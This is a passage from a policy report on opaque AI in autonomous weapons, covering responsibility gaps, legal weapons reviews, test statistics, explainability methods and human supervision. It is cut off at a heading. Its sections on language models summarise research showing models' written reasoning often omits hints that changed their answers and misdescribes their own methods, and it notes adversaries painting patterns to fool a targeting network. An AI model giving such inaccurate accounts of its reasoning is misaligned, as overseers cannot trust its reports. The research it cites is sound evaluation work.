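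The ICRC rejects the comparison between soldiers and machines. It argued in 2021 that humans have the legal duties in either case, so the proper comparison is between people attacking targets they choose and people using autonomous weapons against targets they do not specifically choose. The ICRC also claims that autonomous weapons always make it harder to anticipate and limit the effects of an attack, which is less certain. A crew that drops unguided bombs on a tank beside a school has chosen its target, but it may be less able to limit the harm than a crew that releases a weapon whose seeker reliably recognises tanks.

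### The responsibility gap

Opacity also raises the question of whom to blame when an attack goes wrong. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". We normally hold the operator of a machine responsible because the operator knows how it behaves and can control it. A learning machine can change its behaviour through experience, so its manufacturer and operator may be unable to predict what it will do. Matthias argued that it would be unfair to blame them for actions they could not foresee or prevent, and that society must either give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

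Three years later, the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers could not predict the machine's choices and may have warned that it could choose the wrong targets. The commander ordered the mission, but the more independent the machine is, the less the order determines what it does. Punishing the aircraft would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons is unethical.

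Nathan Wood, who also wrote on opacity with Rebera, argued in a 2023 taxonomy that people usually present the gap as a problem for all autonomous weapons, even though these weapons differ widely. For example, if a commander sends Harpy into an area where a civilian transmitter matches its target profile, it is clear who is at fault, because anyone trained on Harpy knows that it dives on matching signals. Blame is harder to assign if the example drone attacks a van because of a cue that nobody had discovered. If the drone has also been learning since launch, the case comes close to the one Matthias had in mind. Sparrow's aircraft, which has motives of its own, is even further from this report's examples.

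The usual reply is that a human always decides to launch the weapon and remains accountable for that decision. The foreseeability argument strengthens this reply. If it is unlawful to activate a weapon without knowing what could set it off, a commander who does so is at fault from that moment, whatever the weapon later hits. The two arguments therefore conflict to some extent, because the more firmly the law forbids commanders to use weapons whose behavior they cannot foresee, the fewer deaths there are for which nobody is to blame.

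A smaller gap remains between breaking the law of war and committing a war crime. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, although some tribunals have accepted recklessness. A commander who wrongly trusted the example drone's test results may have been careless but not criminal. Blame can also be hard to divide among the commander, the engineers who chose the training images and the officials who approved the weapon. Opacity makes this harder because investigators may not be able to tell a foolish order from a faulty network. Utrecht proposed that states keep logs detailed enough to reconstruct what a weapon did, though these would not necessarily show why the network flagged the van.

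States are easier to hold responsible than individuals. As Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) explains, a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits, including one that involves AI. A victim's government can therefore seek compensation without proving that any particular officer was guilty. This answers the legal question of who should pay, but not Sparrow's moral question of whether any person could justly be blamed for the death. The ICRC (2019) told the expert group that neither moral nor legal responsibility can pass to a machine. That rules out blaming the drone but doesn't establish which human deserves the blame.

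### Arguments that do not need opacity

If engineers could read the example drone's target profile as easily as they can read the speed threshold in a missile defence system, they could find the misleading cue, tell commanders where it would cause errors and explain each strike afterwards. The third premise of the foreseeability argument would then usually be false and Matthias's gap would mostly close, but several other objections would remain.

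One difficulty is that circumstances can change after launch. A commander could fully understand the weapon's rule for recognising a truck and still not know whether the truck will be carrying soldiers or a fleeing family when the weapon finds it. This difficulty therefore comes from autonomy rather than opacity.

The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, even if the weapons are predictable. One reason is the difficulty of recognizing surrender. The ICRC gives the example of a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and another preparing to shoulder one and fire. Their movements may produce similar sensor data, but it is lawful to attack only the second. Engineers might understand exactly how the software classifies each movement and still be unable to write a rule that covers every way of surrendering.

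The argument from dignity depends least on opacity. According to the ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*, concerns about human agency, dignity and moral responsibility are most acute when autonomous weapons target people directly. On this view, it is wrong to let a machine select a person to kill from sensor data, however accurate or transparent the machine is. Sceptics can answer that killing someone with a shell or missile is no more respectful, and that the dead gain nothing from having been chosen by a human. Defenders reply that a person should at least have faced the decision to kill. Because the disagreement is not about the machine's errors, better engineering cannot settle it.

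Opacity also causes problems that are unrelated to autonomy. If a neural network in Maven mislabels a civilian lorry as a missile launcher, the person who approves the strike may foresee the explosion but be wrong about what it will destroy. The ICRC's proposed ban would not cover this case because it applies only to autonomous weapons.

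## Testing and legal review before use

The state has to find out what a weapon's software responds to before it issues the weapon, because a commander has no time to do so just before an attack. Engineers test the weapon, and lawyers use the results to decide whether the armed forces may have it.

### How a weapons review works

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges each state party to carry out a legal check, called a weapons review, whenever it studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon. Each state decides who conducts the review. In the United States, lawyers in each military service review that service's weapons. This review is separate from the approval by senior officials that the Pentagon has required for some autonomous weapons. Sweden uses a committee that includes doctors and engineers as well as lawyers.

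If a state wanted to buy the example drone, its reviewers would start with a description of the weapon, its intended targets and where the army plans to use it. They would add test results on accuracy and reliability, and medical evidence on the injuries the warhead causes. They would then have to determine whether international law would prohibit the drone's use in some or all circumstances. A treaty might specifically ban the weapon, as one does with blinding lasers. Otherwise, the main questions are whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether it is indiscriminate by nature. Reviewers consider only normal or expected use, since a rifle is not unlawful just because someone could shoot a prisoner with it.

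The reviewers can approve the drone, reject it or attach conditions. They might allow it over desert but not over towns, limit how long it may search, and approve only the version of the software that engineers tested. These conditions protect people only if the operators know about them, so the manual and the training must include them too.

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol. Ukraine told the expert group on 2 September 2026 that some of them have no review procedure, while some states outside the Protocol have effective ones, according to the United Nations transcript. The United States, for example, has never ratified the Protocol but has reviewed weapons since 1974, three years before states adopted it. States do not have to publish their reviews and no outside body checks them, so other governments often cannot tell whether one took place.

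The expert group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), listed reviews and testing as measures states "should" take. Observers objected to this in January, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (Acheson, 2026). By September the draft used "must" for reviews, but only in accordance with each state's legal obligations. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye, which is not a party to the Protocol, stated for the record that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations. On that reading, the text creates no new duty for states outside the Protocol.

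Article 36 covers "means and methods of warfare" as well as weapons, but lawyers disagree about whether it applies to decision-support systems like Maven that only recommend targets. A state that decides it doesn't apply could start using such a system without a weapons review.

### Weapons that change after the review

When reviewers test artillery shells, they can assume that the shells the factory makes next year will behave the same way. They need to know only how widely the shells scatter, because the gun crew is responsible for telling a tank from a tractor. In the example drone, software makes that distinction, so reviewers have to judge how well it does this before anyone knows which vehicles the drone will meet.

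Reviewers can't assume that earlier findings still apply once engineers retrain the drone, because the new version may look and fly exactly like the old one but have new faults. But if the army has to wait for a full review of every update, its drones will keep making mistakes that its engineers already know how to correct. This is a good military reason not to send every small change back to the lawyers.

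The expert group therefore argued about which changes should trigger a new review. The December draft covered those with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. In *Box IV* (2026), Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaigners, asked the group to delete "significant" because states could interpret it too permissively. In September some delegations wanted to remove the whole clause, which Ukraine defended as an important safeguard. Belgium and Mexico had concerns about a newer wording, "substantial". Britain preferred "material" because lawyers who review weapons already use that standard. The chair adopted "material" on 3 September and called terms such as "substantially" unhelpfully ambiguous, according to the United Nations transcript.

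A rule that requires a new legal review after a material change will work if engineers can predict what a change will do. They can usually do this for a larger warhead, but with a neural network they may have to test the new version to find out whether the change was material. An army could test every version on the same set of images and send a version to the lawyers if the error rate changed by more than an agreed amount. This would catch new faults with the kinds of vehicle shown in those images, but not with others.

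If a drone keeps learning in flight, there is no final version to review. The December draft asked states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its "mission parameters" without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. This requirement may not be enough if "mission parameters" means only the area, the duration and the class of target. A drone could stay within all three limits while its network gradually changed what it classified as an armoured vehicle. If the army froze the network before launch, the drone could not adapt during a mission, but it would attack using the version that the reviewers had approved.

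### What an error-free test can prove

Suppose the reviewers will approve the drone only if it wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles. Engineers fly it over civilian vehicles and count the wrong flags. If the true rate of wrong flags is p, the chance of getting one vehicle right is 1 − p. The chance of getting n vehicles right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, as long as the encounters are independent, meaning that the result of one tells you nothing about the next. The engineers then work out which error rate would produce such a perfect run only 5% of the time:

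- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
- p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

Statisticians call this value the 95% upper bound on the error rate. To bring it down to 1 in 1,000, the drone needs about 3,000 encounters without a wrong flag. If its true error rate were higher than 1 in 1,000, it would have less than a 5% chance of making no wrong flags in that many encounters. A test that allows one wrong flag needs about 4,750 encounters, and one that allows two needs about 6,300.

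Even a drone that meets the standard can easily fail the test:

| True rate of wrong flags | Chance of 3,000 encounters without an error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% |

A drone that is twice as good as the standard will therefore fail the test more than three times out of four. An army may be tempted to repeat the test until the drone passes, but a pass after repeated attempts is much weaker evidence. Even at an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the drone would wrongly flag a civilian vehicle about once every two searches in the town with 490 of them.

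Testers can also easily overestimate the number of independent encounters. Suppose engineers collect 3,000 video frames, 50 of each of 60 vehicles. If the network treats every frame of the same vehicle alike, the test contains only 60 independent encounters, and the upper bound is about 5% rather than 0.1%.

An army that retrains the drone every month would need about 36,000 error-free encounters a year to show that every version meets the standard. The engineers would also need new test images for each version. Once they have adjusted the network to correct its mistakes on one set, a perfect score on that set shows only that the corrections worked.

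### Trials that resemble the conditions of use

The upper bound applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Suppose the drone wrongly flags half of all vans that carry ladders but makes no mistakes with other vehicles. If the army tests it in a place without such vans, the drone will pass all 3,000 encounters. If it then searches a town where 12% of civilian vehicles are vans with ladders, it will wrongly flag 6% of all civilian vehicles, or 60 times the bound from the test.

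Yet a test with ten of these vans would almost certainly have revealed the fault, since the drone would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. Testing a wide range of vehicles and conditions is therefore more useful than adding thousands of similar encounters. But someone has to think of including the vans, which would be easier if the drone's makers could find out which features the network relies on.

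Testing every combination of conditions separately soon becomes impractical. Five kinds of terrain, four kinds of light and three camera angles give 60 combinations. At 3,000 encounters each, testing the drone would take 180,000 encounters. The army could avoid much of this testing by approving the drone for only a few combinations.

A simulator can generate thousands of test scenes overnight, including ones that would be dangerous to stage, such as a school bus overtaking a tank under fire. However, the scenes contain only what their designers put in, and the network may respond differently to simulated images than to real ones.

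The December draft called for "realistic simulations of their use in operational environments". By 2 September the word "realistic" had been removed, and Australia and Mexico wanted it restored. Mexico argued that tests must reflect the unpredictability of real combat because the systems have limitations and may be biased. Ukraine said simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Britain wanted to require simulations only "when necessary", since a state might establish a weapon's performance by other means. Spain was satisfied with a simple requirement to test.

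Utrecht University was more concerned about the deletion of "variable" before "environments". It feared that states could then test a weapon in a narrow range of places unlike those where they would use it. It suggested testing in "representative and anticipated" environments, with simulations as one possible method. In August, the ICRC had also argued for tests in realistic and variable environments.

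Britain is right that simulations are not always necessary, because a field trial can provide better evidence. But Utrecht's wording comes closest to what the calculation requires, because a simulation of a desert can look realistic and still provide no evidence about vans in a town.

Stop Killer Robots went further in March and warned that simulations can indicate only how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave. That distinction is less helpful than it sounds, because a neural network is normally deterministic too. Once engineers freeze it, it gives the same scores whenever it receives the same image. Its behaviour is still hard to predict because nobody can test every image it might receive, or read its parameters to find out which ones will fool it. The coalition's warning is more convincing for swarms, where testers would also have to cover the many possible interactions between drones.

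### Enemies who look for the weakness

Even a perfectly representative test would go out of date once the enemy began to study the drone, because the enemy could then choose encounters that the calculation treats as random draws.

Suppose an unusual pattern on a vehicle's roof makes the drone flag it as armoured, and 1 civilian vehicle in 100,000 has that pattern or a similar one. The pattern has a 97% chance of never appearing in 3,000 random encounters with civilian vehicles. An enemy who discovers it, perhaps by experimenting on a captured drone, could paint it on every delivery van in a town to make the drone waste its ammunition or kill civilians, and might find a different pattern that hides tanks.

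An enemy can also deceive a Harpy by imitating a radar with a cheap transmitter, but the Harpy's engineers can foresee that trick and warn its users. With a neural network, testers have to search for such tricks, usually by acting as the enemy and trying to fool the network. Even if they find none, the enemy still might. It is therefore important to keep testing the weapon after it enters service and to withdraw it quickly if the enemy finds a weakness.

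### The Pentagon's testing office

The United States has shrunk the office that oversees much of this testing. Congress set up the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to judge independently whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut staff and end any work that was redundant or not legally required. He expected this to save $300 million a year and help get the best weapons to troops faster, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

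GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes what followed:

| | Before the cuts | After the cuts | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025) | 45 (January 2026) |
| Of these, in land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Programmes overseen | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) | – |

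Breaking Defense gives a higher starting figure of 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled. The list of programmes is shorter partly because the office lost staff and partly because it dropped some programmes that the military had cancelled or merged.

GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes. But staff told its auditors that they now had too many programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, which made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults. Their warning is a forecast and doesn't measure how many faults they have already missed. Breaking Defense names electronic warfare as one of the gaps in expertise. Specialists in that field know how an enemy might jam or deceive a sensor, so their absence matters particularly for autonomous weapons.

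In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on the Pentagon's fast-track route for new weapons (Scanlon 2026, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*). Staff told GAO they were concerned that the services could use this route to avoid some tests.

The Pentagon can develop weapons faster without testing them less. GAO has also recommended that it involve testers from the start and test weapons repeatedly during development, partly on digital twins, which are computer models that engineers keep updating to match the real weapon. That would suit software that changes every month, but a smaller office will find it harder to check whether the models are accurate.

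In August 2026 the office also removed its annual reports from public view. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). A list of the conditions in which a weapon failed its tests would help an enemy defeat it, but the reports were unclassified and some had been public for years, so adversaries have had time to copy them. POGO, an American watchdog group, found the reports still on the Pentagon's website on 17 August, with no links to them, and posted its own copies.

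## Explaining a system's outputs

If the example drone flags a builder's van as armoured, a test can show engineers the mistake but not which feature of the van caused it. Without knowing the cause, they can't tell which other vehicles are at risk. Research on finding such causes is called explainable AI. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, did much to make the field prominent by funding a dozen teams from 2017 to 2021.

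An explanation is faithful if it identifies what caused the output. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may do harm, because engineers who think they have found the fault stop looking for it.

### Heat maps and feature attribution

A heat map colours the parts of a picture that contributed most to a label. The simplest kind, a saliency map, adapts the calculation used in training to work out how much the score for a label such as "armoured" would change if each pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, does this for a late layer of the network, where each number summarises a patch of the picture. Its maps are blurrier than saliency maps but often steadier.

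Heat maps have exposed faults in networks. Shaya describes an experiment in which Heiligers and Huizing applied Grad-CAM to a network that recognised vehicles in radar images with 97.6% accuracy. The heat maps indicated that the network relied on the background for six of the ten kinds of vehicle. From those maps, an engineer would know to test the network on images with different backgrounds.

It is hard to check whether a map shows what the network used. People can mark where the tank is in a picture, but they can't mark what the network relied on, because that evidence is internal and may lie elsewhere in the picture. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that a map can therefore highlight the target and still misrepresent what the network used. If the map highlights the grass instead, the map may be wrong, or the network may have relied on the grass.

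One solution is to plant a false cue, so that it is known what the explanation should point to. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, added a small white square to the corner of every training picture of a car, and the network learned to treat the square as a sign of a car. In test pictures with the square, the hottest point of the map fell on it 96% of the time for saliency maps and 100% for Grad-CAM. In pictures without the square, the hottest point still fell on that corner 56% of the time for saliency maps and 92% for Grad-CAM.

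Grad-CAM can also fail to reveal that a missing cue caused an error. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by a patch that researchers had added to the training pictures. When it misclassified a picture without the patch, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, and the researchers had to go back to the training pictures to find the cause. The example drone might likewise miss a tank with no aerial because every tank in its training images had a long one, and a heat map couldn't highlight the missing aerial.

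Another way to check a map is to delete the pixels it ranks highest and see whether the score falls. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, reviews earlier tests of this and other kinds. Some maps could be insensitive to the network's parameters, a serious flaw in something meant to explain the network. Several methods ranked features little better than chance. But deletion can mislead, because an image with missing pixels is unlike any the network was trained on. Shaya cites an experiment in which removing the background cut a network's accuracy from 98% to 33%, almost as low as the 27% it scored with the vehicle masked. The network may have relied on the grass, or a vehicle on a blank background may have been too unlike its training images for it to classify reliably.

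Other methods assign each feature a number instead of a colour. SHAP, one of the most widely used, is based on the Shapley values that Li and colleagues calculated for vehicle, shadow and background. Its numbers add up to the difference between the network's output and its average output on a set of comparison examples, called the baseline. Suppose two networks score a van according to the length of the object on its roof, and the baseline is a bare roof:

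| Length of object | Network A's "armoured" score | Network B's "armoured" score |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 metres (the van) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3.5 metres | 0.95 | 0.3 |

For both networks, SHAP credits the object with 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An engineer might conclude that a longer ladder would make a van look even more like a tank, which is true of network A and false of network B. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that, for models as flexible as neural networks, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the output will respond when a feature changes. The theorem doesn't mean that these methods always fail, but an engineer can't tell from the numbers alone when they have.

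As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the model many times with the feature altered. For the drone, engineers would edit ladders of different lengths onto pictures of vans and record the scores. This is slower and less elegant than a heat map, but it measures the behaviour the engineers want to know about.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "without the ladder, the drone would have labelled this van civilian". Anyone with access to the network can test that claim by removing the ladder from the picture. Ideally the change is as small as possible, because a large one, such as replacing the van with a bicycle, explains little about the original label. With pictures, however, the smallest change often consists of faint alterations to scattered pixels that mean nothing to a person, so engineers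 have to restrict the search to changes that people can recognise.

Users of a language model can ask it for a counterfactual. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested how well seven models answer. In one task, a model had to predict whether a house cost more than $1.5 million from its floor area and its number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The researchers ran each model on every possible combination of these inputs, so they knew exactly where its answer changed.

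When asked for a change that would reverse their prediction, the models usually gave one that worked but was far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3, asked what would raise a house's value above $1.5 million, set every feature to its maximum in 46% of cases. When asked for the smallest such change, the models tended to give one too small to reverse the prediction. In a similar task about people's incomes, asking for the smallest change reduced the share of changes that worked from 97% to 36%. If an analyst asked such a model what would take a building off a target list, it might only describe a completely different building that would not be on the list.

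### Models built to be readable

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should build readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She reasoned that if an explanation agreed with the opaque model in every case, it would be equivalent to that model and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases.

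This applies most clearly to surrogate models, simple models that engineers train to imitate an opaque one. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, notes that they are only approximations, and that some scholars call the result "ersatz understanding". Suppose a short decision tree matches the example drone's output on 95% of the 500 vehicles in a town. The 25 it gets wrong could easily include the vans with ladders that the engineers most need to understand.

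Rudin also used a pair of heat maps to show that such pictures can reveal which parts of an image a network used without revealing how it used them. One map marked the evidence that a photograph showed a Siberian husky and the other marked the evidence that it showed a flute, yet the two looked almost the same.

Readable models work well when the inputs already mean something, such as the speed and heading of an incoming missile. They are harder to build for pictures, where no single pixel represents a turret. Rudin and colleagues have built image networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. A user might see that the drone matched a roof in the new picture with a tank's roof in a training picture, and can reject the match if it is absurd. However, a neural network still calculates the similarity, and it may have matched the roofs because of their colour.

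DARPA's programme started from the common assumption that readable models are less accurate, but some of its results were more encouraging. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek, the programme's manager, reports a technique that raised accuracy on pictures of aircraft from 87.5% to 88.9% by comparing the evidence for each new label with the evidence the network had used in training. The gain was small and came from adding an explanation method to an opaque network, so Rudin's proposal still needs its own test on military images.

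### Features inside the network

Engineers can also look inside a network for patterns of activity that correspond to something a person can name. They show it thousands of pictures and record which patterns become strong when, say, a gun barrel is in view. Then they suppress a pattern and check whether the "armoured" score falls. This second step is essential because a pattern might accompany gun barrels without affecting the score. If suppressing one pattern made the drone stop flagging vans with ladders while it still flagged tanks, its engineers would have good evidence of what had gone wrong.

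Tracing a network's internal steps comes closer to the actual cause of an output than a heat map does, but the results are still patchy. In 2025, Anthropic researchers used this method on one of the company's language models and reported a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. An incomplete account can show that a network uses a particular cue, but it can't rule out others.

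In one example, the model added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a precise calculation of the last digit. When researchers asked how it had done this, its answer described the method taught in school, carrying the one.

### A language model's stated reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to give an intelligence analyst the explanation they need. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested whether this reasoning mentions what changed a model's answer. Young gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions, then repeated each question with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably caused the switch, so faithful reasoning would mention the hint.

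Across 10,276 such switches, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time, but the rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% depending on the model. It was 53.9% when the hint was the professor's opinion and 35.5% when the hint was that the model had given the same answer before. These figures depend partly on the marking method, since a different automated method gave an overall rate of 82.6%.

A rough keyword search found the hint mentioned in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. If an officer asked a model to assess a building and added that the brigade commander thought it was a headquarters, the answer might therefore cite only the satellite images.

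A model's written reasoning may also have little effect on its answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. In general-purpose models, this changed the answer less than 18% of the time. Some models trained specifically to reason depended on their written steps much more. The test used film reviews and school mathematics, though, and a model may not need written steps for such easy tasks.

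There is also evidence in favour of these explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer to predict its next. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. Five other models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

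gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raised accuracy from 80% to 85%, the gain would be 5 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 25%. Across 18 models, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that it has some access to its own workings.

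But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight on, and its stated reason was a preference for not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. A model's explanations are useful for studying it over thousands of cases, but an analyst with a single target cannot tell whether the explanation for that target is misleading.

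### Who needs an explanation, and when

How much these faults matter depends on who is using the explanation and how long they have to check it.

| Person | Time | What they need to know | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Weeks | Which cue causes an error | Heat maps, edited pictures and internal features |
| Legal reviewer | Weeks or months | Where the weapon is likely to fail | A record of known cues, with test results for each |
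| Operator | Seconds | Whether to doubt this output | A warning that the scene is unlike the training images |
| Investigator | Months | What happened, and whether it could happen again | A log from which to rerun the software |

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explanations are useful mainly to people who design systems or look for faults in them. If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read an explanation before it strikes. Reading the explanations before launch isn't useful either, because they will depend on the angle, light and temperature at which the weapon meets each object. A person supervising a weapon can read an explanation but has very little time to do so. A short explanation may omit the factor that matters, and a long one may take a computer scientist to understand.

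Wood also worries that commanders may assume anyone who can read a system's explanations can operate it, and so neglect to train people on that particular system. As an alternative to explainability, he compares an opaque weapon to an assault dog. A good handler can't read the dog's mind but knows when it is likely to misbehave. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, and doubts that a written description would enable a stranger to do the same.

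Experience gives a handler better grounds for trusting a dog than it gives a commander for trusting software. A handler may work with the same dog for years, but developers may replace a network within weeks. A handler also sees when the dog bites the wrong person. The commander who launched the drone in the example may never learn that the vehicle it destroyed was a builder's van, and so may trust the drone more after a mistake.

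Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, expected more from explanations. She wrote that they would show people the limits of a weapon's ability to tell civilians from combatants, though they would not improve that ability. Testers could see which signals a weapon had responded to in a simulator. Commanders could then decide which tasks to give it, and would be easier to hold responsible for that decision. She acknowledged that these benefits depended on the success of DARPA's programme and similar research.

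Most of these benefits arise before the weapon is used in battle, so Salmanowitz and Wood disagree less than they seem to. They differ over supervised weapons, where Salmanowitz thought explanations would help operators spot mistakes early. She also suggested that a weapon could be programmed to attack only if its own explanation met certain criteria. That would be risky unless the explanations were faithful, and perhaps even then. If the example drone could attack only when its heat map highlighted the vehicle rather than the background, a van with a ladder would still pass the test, because the ladder is on the van.

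Wood is probably right that an operator with seconds to decide should not have to interpret a heat map, but explanations can still matter to responsible use. If an explanation helps engineers find the cue that misleads the drone, they can warn about it in the manual, and the commander benefits without ever seeing the explanation.

### Better decisions or more confidence

DARPA's teams tested explanations on about 12,700 people, roughly 1,900 of them under a researcher's supervision. According to Turek, users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved users' performance only if the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could worsen it. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong. The slides include no figures for the size of these effects.

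In one study, an AI checked medical scans for collapsed lungs and explained each answer with similar examples. The radiologists were better at predicting the AI's answers than at diagnosing the condition. That skill is useful for anyone who has to anticipate a system's mistakes, but it did not give the radiologists the right diagnosis.

Other experiments have had mixed results on whether explanations help people catch errors. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reviews several in which people became more accurate when given explanations. It also describes an experiment in which people predicted incomes with help from an AI. Example-based explanations improved accuracy when the AI was right. When it was wrong, explanations that listed the important features tended to make people rely on it too much, which would worsen automation bias,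 the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

An average can hide this problem. Suppose an analyst reviews 100 vehicles that the software has flagged, of which 80 are armoured and 20 are civilian:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicles approved | 76 | 80 |
| Civilian vehicles rejected | 10 | 8 |
| Correct decisions | 86 | 88 |
| Civilian vehicles approved for attack | 10 | 12 |

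Explanations can make an analyst more accurate overall but also more dangerous to civilians. A useful trial should therefore count separately how often analysts mistake civilians for targets and how often they miss real targets, and it should put them under the time pressure of a real operation. Few researchers test explanations on people. MIT Lincoln Laboratory searched 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that only 126 (0.7%) reported such a test.

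### What a log must contain

An investigator has more time than an operator, but can explain an attack only if someone has kept the data. If the drone's log reads only "armoured, 97%, 14:02", the investigator can tell that the drone flagged something, but not what its sensors recorded or why the score was so high.

If the log also records the exact picture and network version, engineers can rerun the network and reproduce the score, unless the network was still learning in flight. They can then remove the ladder from the picture and see whether the score drops. Investigators can therefore use a good log to look for an explanation that nobody had at the time of the attack.

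For the example drone, a log would need to hold at least:

- the version of the software, with an archived copy of its parameters
- the area, duration and target types that the commander set
- the sensor data that the network received, with times and positions
- the scores for every vehicle, including those it did not attack
- any human command, and any loss of contact
- the release of the weapon and whatever the sensors recorded afterwards

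Pictures of the vehicles that the drone left alone help the army work out the drone's error rate in the field. At one byte per pixel, 500 pictures of 128 by 128 pixels take up only about 8 megabytes. But a drone that destroys itself when it attacks has to send them beforehand, which would take about a minute at one megabit per second and might be impossible under jamming.

The log for a decision-support system should also record what the person saw. If a language model summarised intelligence reports, the log should include the reports, the instructions, the summary, the version of the model, and how long the summary was on the screen before the person approved the strike. Language models often involve some randomness, so investigators who run the model again may get a different summary. The original is then the only reliable evidence of what the person read.

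Utrecht University thought the expert group's draft covered traceability less well than predictability, reliability and explainability. According to the United Nations transcript of the group's final session, the university therefore suggested adding to the paragraph on investigations that states "should retain records such as operational logs", with enough detail to "recount and review" how a weapon had functioned.

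Britain understood traceability more broadly, as the ability to reconstruct a system's life cycle, the origins of its data and the logic behind its outputs. It thought this so close to explainability that the text could mention explainability alone. The example drone shows why the two are worth distinguishing. An army can record every picture and score without being able to explain any of them, and even excellent explanation methods are of no use if it has no picture to apply them to.

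Utrecht's wording would be easy for most armed forces to accept, partly because it uses "should" rather than "must" and lets each state decide what to log. A state could keep the scores but not the pictures and claim to have complied. Its investigators could not then rerun the network on the pictures of the van.

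## What a human supervisor can catch

Armed forces often respond to critics of opaque targeting software by saying that a person checks its output before anyone fires. The value of that check depends on how many of the software's mistakes the person catches. The person may see a full video or only a label, and may have a day or ten seconds to check the output. They may also know nothing about the target except what the software has shown them.

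### The arithmetic of approval

Suppose the example drone no longer attacks on its own but sends an analyst a picture of each vehicle it flags. In the town with 10 armoured and 490 civilian vehicles, an average search produces 9.5 correct flags and 9.8 wrong ones. If the analyst approves all the correct flags, the outcome depends on how many wrong ones they reject:

| Wrong flags rejected | Civilian vehicles attacked per search | Civilian share of vehicles attacked |
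|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 | 51% |
| 50% | 4.9 | 34% |
| 80% | 2.0 | 17% |
| 90% | 1.0 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 1% |

An analyst who rejects nine wrong flags in ten is doing well, yet still approves an attack on about one civilian vehicle per search.

Faster reviews can greatly increase the number of mistaken approvals. Suppose half the flags are wrong, and the analyst rejects 90% of the wrong ones after ten minutes with each picture but only 50% after 20 seconds. At ten minutes each, the analyst reviews 6 pictures an hour and approves an average of 0.3 wrong flags. At 20 seconds each, the analyst reviews 180 an hour and approves an average of 45 wrong flags, which is 150 times as many mistaken approvals from 30 times as many reviews.

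Those rejection rates are invented. Armies rarely publish real ones, so most of the evidence comes from experiments.

### Experiments on automation bias

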